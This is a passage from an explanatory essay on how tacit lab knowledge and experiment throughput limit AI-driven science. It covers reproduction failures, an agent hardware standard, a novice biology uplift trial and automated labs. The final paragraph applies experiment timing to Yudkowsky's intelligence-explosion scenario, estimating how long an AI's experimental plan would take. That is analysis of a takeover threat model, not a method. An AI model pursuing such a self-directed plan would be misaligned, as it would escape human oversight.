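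A harder material in the same project took 25 rounds of experiments, and only 11.5% of attempts to reproduce it succeeded. The main problem was oxygen leaking through poor seals. After the researchers replaced the seals and improved their maintenance, the success rate rose to 68%, although they still could not confirm that they had made the intended material. The missing knowledge was about one particular furnace and could not have been learned from reading.

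Some tacit knowledge is easy to write down when someone asks for it. Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, previewed in August 2026, lets users describe a device's quirks and safety limits in ordinary language so that an AI agent can operate it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used the standard to run one type of experiment about three times faster. But when samples foamed at the drug company Genentech, researchers had to help Claude identify the cause of the errors as physical rather than a software bug.

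In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI models could make up for a lack of laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five biology tasks in a laboratory without human guidance. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

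The models may still have helped, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. People with AI tended to get further through the tasks, and a later analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, though the data were also consistent with no benefit. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

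Models have also advanced a great deal since the trial ended in August 2025. GPT-5 became available only in the trial's last few weeks. GPT-6 Astra, released more than a year after the trial ended, did far better on robot tasks than GPT-5.5, which is newer than any model in the trial. Robot control is a different skill from teaching a novice, but the trial is weak evidence about what the leading models of late 2026 could do.

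### From missing knowledge to waiting time

Automated laboratories can remove a shortage of data when the goal is narrow and the result is quick to measure, as with dyes. For broader questions, they replace the shortage with a limit on speed:

information gained per day = experiments per day × information gained per experiment

The laboratory mainly determines how many experiments are run, while the learner's choices affect how much each one reveals. In the additive example, choosing the best first test instead of a random one triples the expected information. A better learner could therefore add as much information as two extra laboratories, at least for that test. The low scores on *LabBench* suggest that current models could get much better at choosing experiments.

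Choosing the right experiments matters most when there are too many to run them all. At the protein project's rate of 72,000 tests a year, one laboratory would need almost 2,800 years to test each of the 200 million pairs of human genes once in a single type of cell. Biologists could work much faster by testing many genetic changes in one dish, but each new cell type or drug multiplies the number of combinations. They could use a model to skip most of these tests only if cells follow general rules that the model can learn.

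So far, automated laboratories have mostly worked on specific problems with equipment that people chose and set up. 网易科技's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026) reports that a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University coordinated more than 20 kinds of instrument through over 11,000 experimental steps. The number of steps indicates extensive automation but doesn't measure how much the system learned.

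The limit on speed also affects Yudkowsky's example of an intelligence explosion. If the AI's plan needed 100 rounds of experiments, each taking 20 hours and depending on the results of the last, the experiments would take at least 83 days. An AI that could predict most of the results correctly might need only five rounds, or just over four days.
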